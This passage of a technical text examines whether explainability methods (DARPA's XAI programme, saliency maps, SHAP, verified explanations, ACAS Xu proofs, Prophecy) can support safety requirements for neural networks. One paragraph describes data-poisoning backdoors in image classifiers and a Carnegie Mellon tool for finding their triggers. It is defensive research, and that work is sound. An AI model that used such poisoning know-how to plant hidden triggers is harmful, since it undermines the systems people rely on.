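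Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, some of them from the Oregon State University group that took part in XAI, warn that traditional prediction tests can give misleading results about a user's mental model. Suppose a drone rates three possible moves at 0.90, 0.89 and 0.10 and makes the first. A user who predicted the second move understands the drone much better than one who predicted the third, but a simple test marks both as wrong. In a later study with 69 participants, the researchers used a measure called "Loss in Value" instead.

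The psychology team was also supposed to write a computer model that predicts how well an explanation will work. The retrospective calls this "a bridge too far", and the team produced a descriptive model instead. Developers therefore still have to test each new kind of explanation on people. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that even the common assumption that more correct explanations help people understand a model better had not been tested at controlled levels of correctness. They then ran such a study with 200 participants.

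### What helped users and what did not

Matt Turek, who took over the programme in 2019, summarised the user studies in a set of slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. He reported that people prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give decisions. This preference is little evidence that a system is safe, since people may also like an explanation that is wrong.

He also found, more usefully, that explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need help. They help more when the AI is wrong, and are especially valuable in unusual cases. But interpreting an explanation takes mental effort, which can make people perform worse. The results can also change over time, so a short experiment may not show how someone will use a system after months of practice. The summary does not report the size of any of these effects.

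In one study, radiologists looked at chest scans for a collapsed lung. Software developed by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained an algorithm's answers by showing similar examples from its training data. The radiologists predicted the algorithm's answers better than they predicted whether patients had the condition. The examples may have taught them how the algorithm behaves, but a doctor who can predict its answer still needs to recognise when that answer is wrong.

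The clearest figures concern a network's accuracy rather than its users. Guided Zoom, a technique from the University of California, Berkeley team, checks which part of an image led to an answer and compares it with the evidence the network used for that answer in training. For example, if a network identifies an aircraft type from its tail but relied on the engines to recognise that type in training, Guided Zoom can change the answer.

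| Photographs | Correct with an ordinary network | Correct with Guided Zoom | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% | 15% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% | 11% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% | 11% |

These are net gains, and Turek does not report how many correct answers Guided Zoom changed to wrong ones. They are still evidence against DARPA's original assumption that explainability reduces accuracy. The retrospective also reports evidence that explainability can improve performance, perhaps because a network that has to produce explanations gets extra guidance in training, but it notes that this may not hold in every case.

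The result most relevant to safety assurance came from Carnegie Mellon University. An attacker can "poison" an image classifier by tampering with its training data, so that it gives a wrong answer whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in an image. The Carnegie Mellon tool produces altered images that suggest what the trigger might look like. A person picks out a suspicious patch or colour, adds it to other images and checks whether the classifier fails. As of September 2020, people using the tool did better than automated systems alone. The researchers also found that an attacker does not need the exact trigger, so people other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned classifier.

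Such a trigger is an unintended function that requirements-based tests would be unlikely to find. The tool shows that an explanation method can help to expose one. But it was built to look for a hidden pattern that makes the classifier fail. There is no such pattern in a pedestrian detector that misses wheelchair users because its training images contained none.

The Berkeley team also let people give a self-driving system advice as written rules. Turek reports that this improved safety and trust, and raised trust significantly more than explanations did. But more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy, which is why DARPA measured appropriate trust.

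### How much of this concerned requirements?

Very little of the programme addressed traceability or certification. In the technical part of its call, DARPA did not ask for links between requirements and parts of a model, or for evidence that a certification authority could use. The call's measures of success concern the user, and a system could do well on all of them even if nobody had written a safety requirement for it.

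DARPA's call for proposals mentions test operators who decide how and when to use a new autonomous system, partly because conditions in the field often differ from those in the design specification. Oregon State University's project was about acceptance testing, in which a customer checks a system before agreeing to use it. The team trained another network to pick out a few features behind each decision of a game-playing program, and experts could then describe these features. The team's interface was meant to help a tester find the important moments among thousands of decisions.

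*From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the team's aim as helping users answer questions such as "In what circumstances would you want this AI to make decisions on your behalf?" An engineer who defines an operational design domain (ODD) asks much the same question. But testers answer it by watching a sample of the AI's decisions, so their answers have the same limits as other testing from the outside.

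Turek's slides include a timeline that shows explanations also being used for verification, acceptance tests and reviews by regulators. He labels the timeline "notional", and none of the results he presents involves a regulator's review. He suggests that developers could use the Rutgers examples for verification and validation, but he does not say which requirement they would verify.

This gap exists largely because users and assessors need to know different things. An analyst using the system asks why it flagged a particular video, and can ignore the system if the reason is poor. An assessor has to judge, before anyone uses the system, how it will behave throughout its ODD. Even thousands of good explanations of individual decisions are not enough for that judgement, because the next decision may be different.

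Some safety functions also leave no time for an explanation. SMIRK's detector starts when a collision is less than four seconds away, and a driver cannot study a heatmap before the car brakes. XAI's findings are more relevant to advisory functions, such as the Collins altitude program, where a pilot has time to question the advice. Explanations help most when the AI is wrong, so they could make the pilot a better safeguard. However, advisory functions tend not to need a trace to the inside of the network.

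An assessor also has to know where an explanation comes from. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) argue that a plausible explanation may be enough for someone using a service robot, but that checking compliance requires one based on the actual decision process. They say some XAI teams use information from inside the network, but note that nothing guarantees the explanation and the decision came from the same operation.

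DARPA never promised to solve the assessor's problem, so it would be unfair to call the programme a failure. But engineers should not cite it as evidence that explainability makes a neural network certifiable.

### From explanation to assurance

At the end of the programme, its managers released the XAI Toolkit, a public collection of the teams' code, papers and reports. They hoped that people who have to validate AI systems would use it. The Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E), which judges whether military systems work in realistic conditions, listed the programme among its projects of interest in *XAI* (2022). Neither the toolkit nor the listing provides an accepted method for showing that a system meets a requirement.

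DARPA addressed assurance more directly in a separate programme, Assured Autonomy, announced in 2017. Its researchers worked on ways to verify vehicles and other physical systems with learned components before use, monitor them in operation, and update their safety cases as new evidence arrives. This work fits an assessor's needs better than XAI did, because none of it depends on interpreting the weights.

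The second half of Turek's slides is about judging decisions that have no right answer, such as choices between several bad options in an emergency. He proposes giving the same scenarios to an AI system and a group of reference decision-makers, and measuring how closely their responses match. This method compares behaviour, so it does not need the system to explain its decisions. It could help where engineers cannot specify the correct output, but the choice of reference group largely determines what counts as acceptable.

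In 2026, DARPA invited proposals for a programme called CLARA. Military Aerospace's *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes it as combining machine learning with rule-based reasoning, for uses such as planning military operations or treating patients with several conditions. Engineers could trace a requirement in the usual way to a written rule, such as a medical system's rule never to prescribe two particular drugs together. The learned part would still be opaque, so the benefit depends on how much of the safety argument can rely on the rules. Proposals were due in April 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

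A larger effort began in June 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out research problems for universities, which DARPA chose with the US National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is mainly about large general-purpose models and agents for national security, but several of the problems also arise in pedestrian detectors.

One problem is to find which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision and to predict how they will behave under stress. The document criticises many current methods for showing only that a feature correlates with an output. It also warns that automating explanations could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much. XAI's call, by contrast, had suggested that software might "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning.

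Another problem is establishing provenance, a verifiable record of where a system's data, code and models came from and what has changed since the last version. Proposed tools include "diff testing", which compares the behaviour of two versions of a model. For a retrained pedestrian detector, this could help find negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

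Through AI Forge, DARPA also asks researchers for evidence that supports an assurance case, and for tests of resistance to attack that certification officials can rely on. The XAI call included neither request. The AI Forge website, run by GovSignals, now lists AI assurance as a separate research area from interpretability, control and robustness. One of the two topics in that area is how to justify continued trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change. DARPA has moved closer to the questions a safety assessor asks, but AI Forge is so far a list of problems for researchers to solve.

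## Can an explanation count as evidence that a requirement is met?

In a safety project, an explanation can be a requirement or evidence that a requirement is met. For example, a runway sign reader might be required to show the pilot why it cannot read a sign, and engineers can test this like any other function. It is much harder to use explanations as evidence that a car will stop for pedestrians, because that requirement also covers images nobody has seen yet.

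### Writing a testable requirement

A requirement that a system be "explainable" is too vague to test. In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (2019), Köhl, Baum and colleagues proposed a template with blanks for who needs the explanation, in what context, and what they need to understand. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) uses almost the same wording for its top-level requirement. According to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026), by Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, Chazette and colleagues objected that the template leaves open what exactly to explain. Chazette and colleagues' own definition requires an explanation to enable the person to understand, and a tester can check whether it does.

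*From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a bad requirement. It called for explanations to make a mathematics app's interface "easier to understand", with suggestions such as tooltips and clear error messages. It did not specify which parts of the interface confused people, when the explanations should appear, or how to check that they worked. A requirements engineer had written it with a tool that checks drafts against ten quality properties, including verifiability.

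For the runway sign reader, a testable version could have three parts (the numbers are invented):

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Display | When the reader cannot read a sign, it shall show the pilot the cause (fog, glare or an obstruction) within one second |
| Understanding | In a simulator, at least 27 of 30 pilots shall correctly name the displayed cause within three seconds |
| Correctness | In 1,000 test images with a known cause, the reader shall display the right cause at least 950 times |

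Without the last part, a reader that always gave fog as the cause could pass, because the pilots would correctly name the cause shown on the display.

Practitioners find such requirements hard to write. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024), Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies. Ten had trouble explaining models to non-technical people, seven lacked standard approaches, and six struggled to understand the models themselves. By the researchers' count, only one defined explainability in terms of safety, and he meant bias against people. One interviewee, an AI safety expert, suggested giving users measures of robustness and performance instead of describing the model's inner workings, which amounts to treating the model as a black box.

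Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, watched eight practitioners at Daimler Truck write explainability requirements for a real driver-assistance feature, Active Side Guard Assist. The practitioners did not agree on what an explanation was, and their brainstorming drifted towards more familiar topics such as performance. They were also unsure how to make the requirements measurable. When reviewing the requirements, they often discussed the wording rather than whether the explanations would help anyone. These findings are preliminary and come from one company, but they show how starting without agreeing on what an explanation is can make later testing impossible.

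People may also need something other than an account of how the model works. Sporsem and colleagues followed a team whose model predicts a baby's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The team tried several explanation methods, but none satisfied the clinicians. A simple graph of the prediction worked better because the clinicians could compare it with their own assessment. This approach requires an expert who can judge each case, which a car that brakes automatically doesn't have.

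### What an assessor would need

Sheh and Monteath sort explanations along three dimensions so that engineers can match what an application needs to what a model can provide. The table applies their scheme to a stop-sign detector.

| Dimension | Easier to provide | Harder to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A separate method works out a plausible reason afterwards | The reason comes from the process that made the decision |
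| Depth | Which parts of the image mattered, and perhaps how | How the training data led to this behaviour |
| Scope | Why the detector gave this answer | How it would decide in other cases |

An accident investigator may need only the reason for one decision, but an assessor needs to know how the detector will decide in future. For compliance, Sheh and Monteath want the explanation to give a reason from the decision process itself and to cover how the model came to behave as it does. They acknowledge that nobody could understand a printout of every weight and every neuron's activity, even though it would also come from the decision process.

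Most explanation methods for neural networks are post-hoc, meaning that they are separate from the network and explain its outputs after training.

### Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP

A saliency map highlights the pixels that mattered most for an output. In the simplest version, a program calculates the gradient for each pixel, which is how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and colours the pixels with the largest effect.

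LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) explains a network's output without access to its weights. It makes many altered copies of an image, for example by hiding different patches, and runs the network on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, in which copies closer to the original count more. If hiding one patch lowers the "stop sign" score much more than hiding any other, that patch is the main part of the explanation.

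SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses the Shapley value, a formula that can also divide a failure limit among a car's components. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) describe the inputs as players in a game and the model's prediction as the gain they share. SHAP starts from a reference case and switches the inputs one at a time to their actual values. It then averages each input's effect on the prediction over every possible order of switching.

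The two-neuron collision timer from the discussion of structural coverage is small enough to do this by hand. It should warn of any object less than four seconds away. With distance *d* and closing speed *v*, it gives an alert if this output is above zero:

output = max(0, 4*v* − *d*) − 3 × max(0, 10 − *v*)

Suppose a reviewer asks why the timer gave no alert at 10 metres and 5 metres per second, using 60 metres and 20 metres per second as the reference.

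| Distance | Speed | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m (reference) | 20 m/s (reference) | 20 |
| 10 m | 20 m/s | 70 |
| 60 m | 5 m/s | −15 |
| 10 m | 5 m/s | −5 |

Changing the distance raises the output by 50 (from 20 to 70) if it is changed first, but by only 10 (from −15 to −5) if it is changed after the speed. The distance's share is the average of the two, +30. The same calculation for speed gives −35 and −75, so its share is −55. The two shares add up to −25, which is the change in output from 20 to −5.

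The object is two seconds away, so the timer should have given an alert. The explanation for why it didn't is that the short distance favoured an alert, but the low speed outweighed it. This sounds reasonable because a slower approach leaves more time. Without its faulty second neuron, the timer would have given an alert, with shares of +30 and −40. The faulty timer's explanation has the same signs and ranking, so a reviewer who doesn't already know the right answer has little reason to suspect a fault.

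### Does the explanation match the network?

In this example, SHAP's numbers at least come from the network's outputs. With images, it is harder to tell whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network computes. If a saliency map shows the outline of a bird, the outline may come from the photograph and have little to do with what the network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests of whether a saliency map reflects what a network has learned. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. Second, they trained a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images, so its maps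 should also differ from the original network's.

Simple gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients from a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same when the researchers randomised the weights, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using the network. The map from a method called integrated gradients still showed a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but it no longer matched the original map in which pixels counted for or against the answer. People who judged these maps by eye could easily have missed the difference.

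Later studies complicated the results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the checks depends on the images, and that Guided Backpropagation passes the checks on specially designed tasks with several objects in each image. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that a version of SHAP for neural networks responds to random weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports the same for the maps of an image classifier designed to be easier to interpret.

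An assessor therefore cannot rely on a list of approved methods. The team would have to repeat the tests on its own network and images, and passing them would show only that the map depends on the weights. A map of the pixels that suggest a car would also change with the weights, but it would not explain why the network reported a pedestrian.

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, warn that post-hoc explanations can mislead people even when they closely match the model's outputs. These explanations do not capture causes, and a slight change in the input can change them a great deal. Several quite different explanations may also match the outputs equally well, with no way to choose between them.

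### From one output to all outputs

Even a faithful explanation may cover too little. At 60 metres and 20 metres per second, the collision timer's output falls by 1 for each extra metre of distance *d* and rises by 4 for each extra metre per second of speed *v*. These gradients match the requirement exactly, because an object is less than four seconds away when *d* is less than 4*v*. They also depend on the weights, as a faithful explanation should.

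The gradients are the same for every alert at more than 10 metres per second. A reviewer could check 10,000 of these explanations and find each one correct without learning that the 4 becomes a 7 at lower speeds. A safety requirement covers every speed at which the car may drive, so explanations of some outputs cannot show that the timer meets it.

Sheh and Monteath argue more generally that many explanations fit any finite set of decisions, but only one matches the process that produced them. A post-hoc explanation may be wrong for inputs outside that set, and the only general way to find out where is to try more inputs.

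Reviewing a sample of explanations is in effect a form of testing, with the same statistical limits. A reviewer who finds no bad reason in 3,000 randomly chosen explanations can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of outputs have one, but only if the reviewer would recognise every bad reason. The review is also slower than comparing answers with their labels, because a person has to study each explanation, while a program can compare 3,000 answers in minutes. No team could check enough explanations to support a limit like York's 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

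### Right answers for wrong reasons

Explanations can still reveal faults that test scores do not show. If every photograph of a wolf in the test set shows snow, a network that detects snow will score as well as one that recognises wolves.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed LIME, created this fault on purpose for their 2016 paper, *"Why Should I Trust You?"*. They trained a classifier on pictures of wolves in snow and huskies without snow, then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

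The researchers had planted a fault that is easy to see once highlighted, so the experiment doesn't show how often explanations reveal unknown faults. But a pedestrian detector could have a similar fault. If its saliency maps highlight the stripes of a crosswalk more than the person, the team should test it with people who cross elsewhere, as the woman in Tempe did. Those tests would provide the evidence for the safety case. If the maps highlight the person, the team has learned less, because the detector might still rely on the stripes in other images.

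Three of the practitioners Habiba and colleagues interviewed described explanations as a debugging tool for developers. Jia and colleagues go further and use explanations as evidence in a safety case for a system that advises clinicians on when to take a patient off a ventilator. Clinicians may disagree about the best treatment, so there is no complete specification to test against, but they can check whether the system's predictions depend on medically valid factors.

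This works better for a ventilator than for a camera because each of the ventilator's inputs is a clinical factor with a known meaning. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable evidence but cannot assure safety by themselves. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists evidence about a model's internal mechanisms as one of seven kinds of evidence, alongside tests, formal proofs and data from operation.

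### Where interpretability fits in a safety case

Ward and Habli provide a reusable argument that a model is interpretable enough for its purpose. Engineers have to show that they chose a suitable and faithful explanation method, and that the right people get the explanations at the right time and place, in a format they can understand.

One example is a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease with two neural networks. One turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and the other uses only that map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral.

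| Part of the argument | Claim about the eye system |
|---|---|
| Method | The system first maps the tissues and then makes a diagnosis, as clinicians do |
| Context | Clinicians see the map in the clinic alongside each diagnosis |
| Format | Clinicians already know how to read such maps |

The explanation is faithful because the map is a step in producing the diagnosis. If the map shows fluid where the scan has none, a clinician can reject the diagnosis without interpreting the weights of either network.

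The map also lets engineers set separate requirements for the two networks, with one error limit for the map and another for the diagnosis, and test each network on its own. A car maker could do the same by using one network to outline people and road markings, and another to judge who is about to cross. Each requirement would still apply to a black box, but each box would be smaller and have a clearer task.

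The pattern's top claim is about interpretability, so it does not show that a system is safe. A wider safety case is needed to connect interpretability to a particular hazard. This is easy for the eye system, because clinicians who understand it can catch some of its mistakes. Nobody checks a pedestrian detector's map before the car brakes, so the map would mainly help developers and accident investigators.

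Ward and Habli also distinguish local explanations of one decision from global explanations of the whole model. They say global explanations can support reasoning about all possible future outcomes, which is what an assessor wants. But a global explanation of a neural network is usually a simpler approximation, like the rule that matched the collision timer in 97% of trials, and it can hide a dangerous fault.

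### Explanations with a proof

Formally verified explanations close part of the gap because they cover a whole range of inputs around an example. For the collision timer at 60 metres and 20 metres per second, a verifier could proceed like this:

1. It lets the distance vary from 50 to 70 metres and keeps the speed at 20. The first neuron then gives between 10 and 30 and the second gives 0, so the output is always positive. The verifier has proved that the alert stays on.
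2. It also lets the speed vary from 17 to 23 metres per second. At 70 metres and 17 metres per second the output is 0, so the alert goes off.
3. It therefore keeps the speed fixed. The explanation is that at this speed, the timer gives an alert at every distance from 50 to 70 metres.

No sample of tests could establish this, because that range contains infinitely many distances. With images, the method goes through the pixels in the same way and finds a set that, if unchanged, guarantees the answer even when all the other pixels change by up to a stated amount.

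Verifying larger networks can take a lot of computing. The verifier first estimates the range of possible outputs. If the estimate is too rough to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into one case where a certain neuron is active and one where it is not. In the worst case, each further neuron doubles the number of cases, so 20 neurons could mean about a million.

Verifiers therefore work with a time limit. Earlier methods added a pixel to the explanation whenever time ran out, which could make the explanation very large. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) instead mark such pixels as unknown and let them vary in later steps, which makes it easier to find changes that alter the network's answer. Their method also reuses work from one step in the next.

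The largest network tested has seven layers and about 230,000 neurons that a verifier may have to split. On small colour photographs, the older kind of explanation took more than seven hours per image, and the newer kind took just under two. For handwritten digits of 784 pixels, the newer kind took about 74 minutes and contained an average of 457 pixels, of which 249 were unknown. The 327 pixels outside the explanation could each change by up to a quarter of the range from black to white without altering the answer. These averages come from only three images per data set, and the network was specially trained to make such proofs easier.

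An explanation that covers more than half the image is hard for a person to use, even though the guarantee is sound. SMIRK's detector would also be a much harder case because it has 191 layers, processes full camera images, and draws boxes around people instead of choosing a single label.

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a method that saves effort by checking only for a dangerous mistake. For example, mistaking a stop sign for a "60 kph" sign is much worse than mistaking it for "No Passing". ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they could push the answer from "Stop" towards "60 kph". It then searches for the largest number of top-ranked pixels that can change together by a stated amount without "60 kph" overtaking "Stop". Each check halves the search range, so 1,000 pixels need only about ten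 checks.

This connects the explanation to a hazard, which makes it more useful to a safety engineer than a general heatmap. But the guarantee holds for only one image, and only while all the other pixels stay the same, whereas rain changes the whole picture. Wang and colleagues say the classification stays "Stop", but their basic condition compares only two signs, so the network could still switch to "No Passing".

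If engineers can state a requirement in terms of a network's inputs, they should try to prove the requirement itself. A verifier that checked the collision timer's requirement over all speeds would find the failure at 5 metres per second without explaining any output. If the input is a camera image, engineers cannot define a pedestrian in pixels, so they have to start from example images. A proof for one example covers only limited changes to its pixels. If the same child changes pose, many pixels can change by far more than that, and the proof then does not cover the new image.

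### Using a readable model instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, objects to relying on separate explanations of black-box models in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that such an explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because if it always matched the model, people could use it instead. For important decisions, she recommends a model that people can understand directly.

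Her argument is convincing for the collision timer. A programmer can replace the network with the rule "alert if *d* is less than 4*v*". The rule is its own explanation and applies to every input, so a reviewer can see what happens at 5 metres per second without running a test. Engineers can also trace the requirement to the line of code that implements the rule, as usual.

Jia and colleagues take a more moderate view and prefer a readable model if it performs about as well as the black box. They caution that such a model can become hard to read when it has too many inputs or very different kinds of input. A decision tree with 10,000 branches is too large for a person to read in practice.

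The main objection to Rudin's advice is that it is hard to apply to camera images, because single pixels mean too little to be used in a readable rule. Rudin and colleagues have built bird classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images, so a person can see which beaks the classifier matched. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* describes a classifier that keeps the contributions of different image patches separate. Both reveal more than an ordinary network, but they still use an unreadable network to determine whether two beaks are alike or what a patch contributes.

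Rudin's advice is therefore most useful for the parts of a system that do not interpret images, such as SMIRK's collision timer. The requirement to recognise a pedestrian can still be traced only as far as the network.

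## Can a requirement be traced to parts inside the network?

In 2017, Borg, Englund and Durán asked whether a manufacturer must link a requirement to specific parts of a network. Researchers have since tried to look inside networks by proving that a network has a stated property, deriving rules from the activity of its neurons, or searching for the parts that carry out a particular behaviour.

### Proofs about ACAS Xu

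The standard test case for proofs is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to give its advice, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the drone and another aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, that aircraft's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right.

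Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write a requirement as a region of inputs and a condition the output must meet everywhere in that region. For example, one property in MathWorks' *Define and Verify AI Constituent Requirements for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* is that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" must never be the least likely choice. The region contains every combination of a large distance, a high speed for the drone and a low speed for the other aircraft. A solver either proves that the condition holds throughout the region or finds a counterexample, which is an input that breaks it.

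The two-neuron collision timer, for example, should warn of any object less than four seconds away. It alerts if A − 3B is above zero, where A = max(0, 4*v* − *d*) and B = max(0, 10 − *v*).

Suppose engineers want an alert for every object at a distance *d* of 10 to 15 metres with a closing speed *v* of 5 to 15 metres per second. All these objects are at most three seconds away.

1. The solver calculates a range for each neuron. A lies between 5 and 50, and B between 0 and 5, so the output lies between −10 and 50. This does not settle the question, because the solver has combined the worst value of each neuron without checking that one input produces both.
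2. It splits the problem according to whether B is active. From 10 metres per second upwards, B is zero and the output is 4*v* − *d*, which is at least 25. The solver has proved this half.
3. Below 10 metres per second, the output is 7*v* − *d* − 30. At 15 metres and 5 metres per second this is −10, so the timer gives no alert. The solver reports this input as a counterexample.

In such a small network, the failing half points to neuron B. But when a property holds, the solver does not identify any neuron as the reason. With 300 neurons, a proof can also consist of a great many such cases, each with a different set of active neurons.

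When researchers first tried to prove the ten standard ACAS Xu properties, some checks took days and others never finished. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved the property in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47.

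MathWorks shows one of these counterexamples, in which the other aircraft is 55,950 feet away and flying at 41 feet per second, while the drone is flying at 1,185 feet per second. One of the networks ranks "clear of conflict" last, which violates the property. An engineer can enter the five input values into the network and see the failure without having to trust the solver.

### Where the link ends

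MathWorks also entered the ACAS Xu requirements into its traceability software, which shows what each one links to. The requirement that every network take five inputs links to a line of code that sets up the input layer. The 186 performance requirements have no such line. MathWorks counts them as implemented "by justification", on the grounds that the networks are deep and large enough to be able to satisfy them.

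That justification would apply equally to a network of the same size with random weights, so all the evidence comes from the link between the requirement and the solver's result. This result is much stronger than a test result, but it concerns the network as a whole and does not show how the network works internally.

A proof about a single output also covers only part of what the system has to do. In an encounter between two aircraft, each piece of advice changes their positions, which changes the network's inputs for the next one. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report on a separate competition for this harder problem, in which tools have to prove properties of the network together with the vehicle it controls.

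Assessors also have to trust the tools. In the 2026 competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one result that the organisers counted as incorrect, while the fourth-placed tool gave 94. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, gave none. The organisers want solvers to eventually produce checkable proofs, which would let an assessor rely on a small checking program instead of a large solver.

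### Large networks, tiny regions

Network size is no longer the main obstacle to proof. The competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 18 times as many as SMIRK's detector, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it. The verifier also proved 66 of 72 properties of a shrunken YOLO detector, which is from the same family as SMIRK's and processes images of 52 by 52 pixels.

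But each of these properties, like a verified explanation, covers only limited changes to one existing picture. In another set of tests, the classifier must recognise an object while the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. A car travelling at York's 31 metres per second covers that distance in about a third of a microsecond.

A property about pedestrians would need a region that contains every image with a pedestrian and no others. Engineers usually define a region by setting a range of values for each input, which here is a pixel. Pedestrians can wear black or white coats and stand almost anywhere in the picture, so almost any pixel can be anything from black to white in these images. Ranges wide enough to cover them all would also include images of empty roads, traffic cones and random noise. The property would then wrongly require the detector to find a pedestrian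 on an empty road.

Engineers can avoid defining input regions in pixels by putting an image generator in front of the network. In one of the competition's tests, a generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. Together the two networks have only five inputs, so engineers can state the region in metres. The best tools proved eight of the 21 properties and found counterexamples for 12.

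This is the most promising way to prove that a network using camera images meets a requirement about the road. Its weakness, shared with RBT4DNN's generated tests, is that the proof covers only images the generator can produce.

### Rules from active neurons

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that looks for rules of the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, the output is X". The tool runs the network on many examples and records which neurons in a chosen layer are on (above zero). It then trains a decision tree to predict the output from these records. Each path through the tree that leads to only one output becomes a rule. The tool tests each rule on new examples and can pass it to a solver for proof.

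For the collision timer, one rule would be "if A is on and B is off, the timer gives an alert". This is always true, because the output then equals A. If both neurons are on, the timer sometimes gives an alert and sometimes doesn't, so Prophecy would produce no rule for that case. The timer's fault lies in this case, so an engineer who only checked the rules would miss it. Asking why no rule covers these inputs would reveal the fault.

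Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a small network that reads handwritten digits:

| | Rule for the digit 5 | Rule for the digit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Last, with 10 neurons | The one before, with 32 neurons |
| New images of the digit that it covers | 78% | 18% |
| How often it is right when it applies | 100% | 95% |
| Proof | Complete in 15 seconds | Partial after 20 minutes |

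The rule for 5 reveals little, because it comes close to restating that the network answers 5 when its score for 5 is the highest. The last layer appears to have one neuron for each digit, and the rule requires neuron 5 to be above about 2,200, neuron 9 to be at most 2,664 and all the others to be below 1,800.

The rule for 2 comes from one layer further from the output, so it shows more about how the network reaches its answer, but it covers fewer than one in five of the relevant images. The solver proved that the network does not classify images matching the rule as any digit from 4 to 9, but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. These results suggest that rules further from the output are more informative, less general and harder to prove, though two rules are too few to establish a pattern.

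Gopinath and colleagues also tried the tool on CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions. They looked for rules that predict whether CLIP will correctly tell a car from a truck, using 263,168 numbers from inside the model for each image. On the training images, the main rule for correct answers covered 92% of them and no wrong ones. The percentages they report for new images imply 100 correct answers and 49 wrong ones:

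| CLIP's answer | New images | Images the rule accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 69 |
| Wrong | 49 | 34 |

The rule accepted 69% of both groups, so it was no better than chance. It had probably relied on a coincidence, because with a quarter of a million numbers per image and only a few hundred images, a decision tree will almost always find some that happen to separate the groups. Gopinath and colleagues, however, think the rules show potential.

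Prophecy's most interesting use for traceability is splitting up proofs, which the researchers have done for ACAS Xu. To prove that inputs in region A always lead to output B, they find a neuron pattern σ in a middle layer, then prove separately that A always produces σ and that σ always leads to B. The pattern sits between the requirement and the output, roughly where a low-level requirement would in ordinary software. However, Prophecy derives σ from the finished network, so it describes what the network does, not what anyone intended. An engineer would still have to work out what σ means before judging whether it is the right intermediate step.

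The tool can help with this if the examples are labelled with features that people can name. It then looks for the neuron pattern that goes with a feature rather than an output. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that such rules could serve as a link to high-level requirements. For a pedestrian detector, engineers could look for a pattern that goes with "partly hidden by a car" and check what the detector usually does when that pattern is present.

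### Features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain how a network computes its outputs from its internal parts. Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind language models. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), networks do not naturally decompose into their architectural components, such as neurons and layers. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a link from a requirement to such a neuron would be misleading.

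Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activity that each stand for one thing. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rebuild a layer's activity from a much longer list of features. Only a few of these features may be active at once. People or programs then name each feature based on the inputs that activate it.

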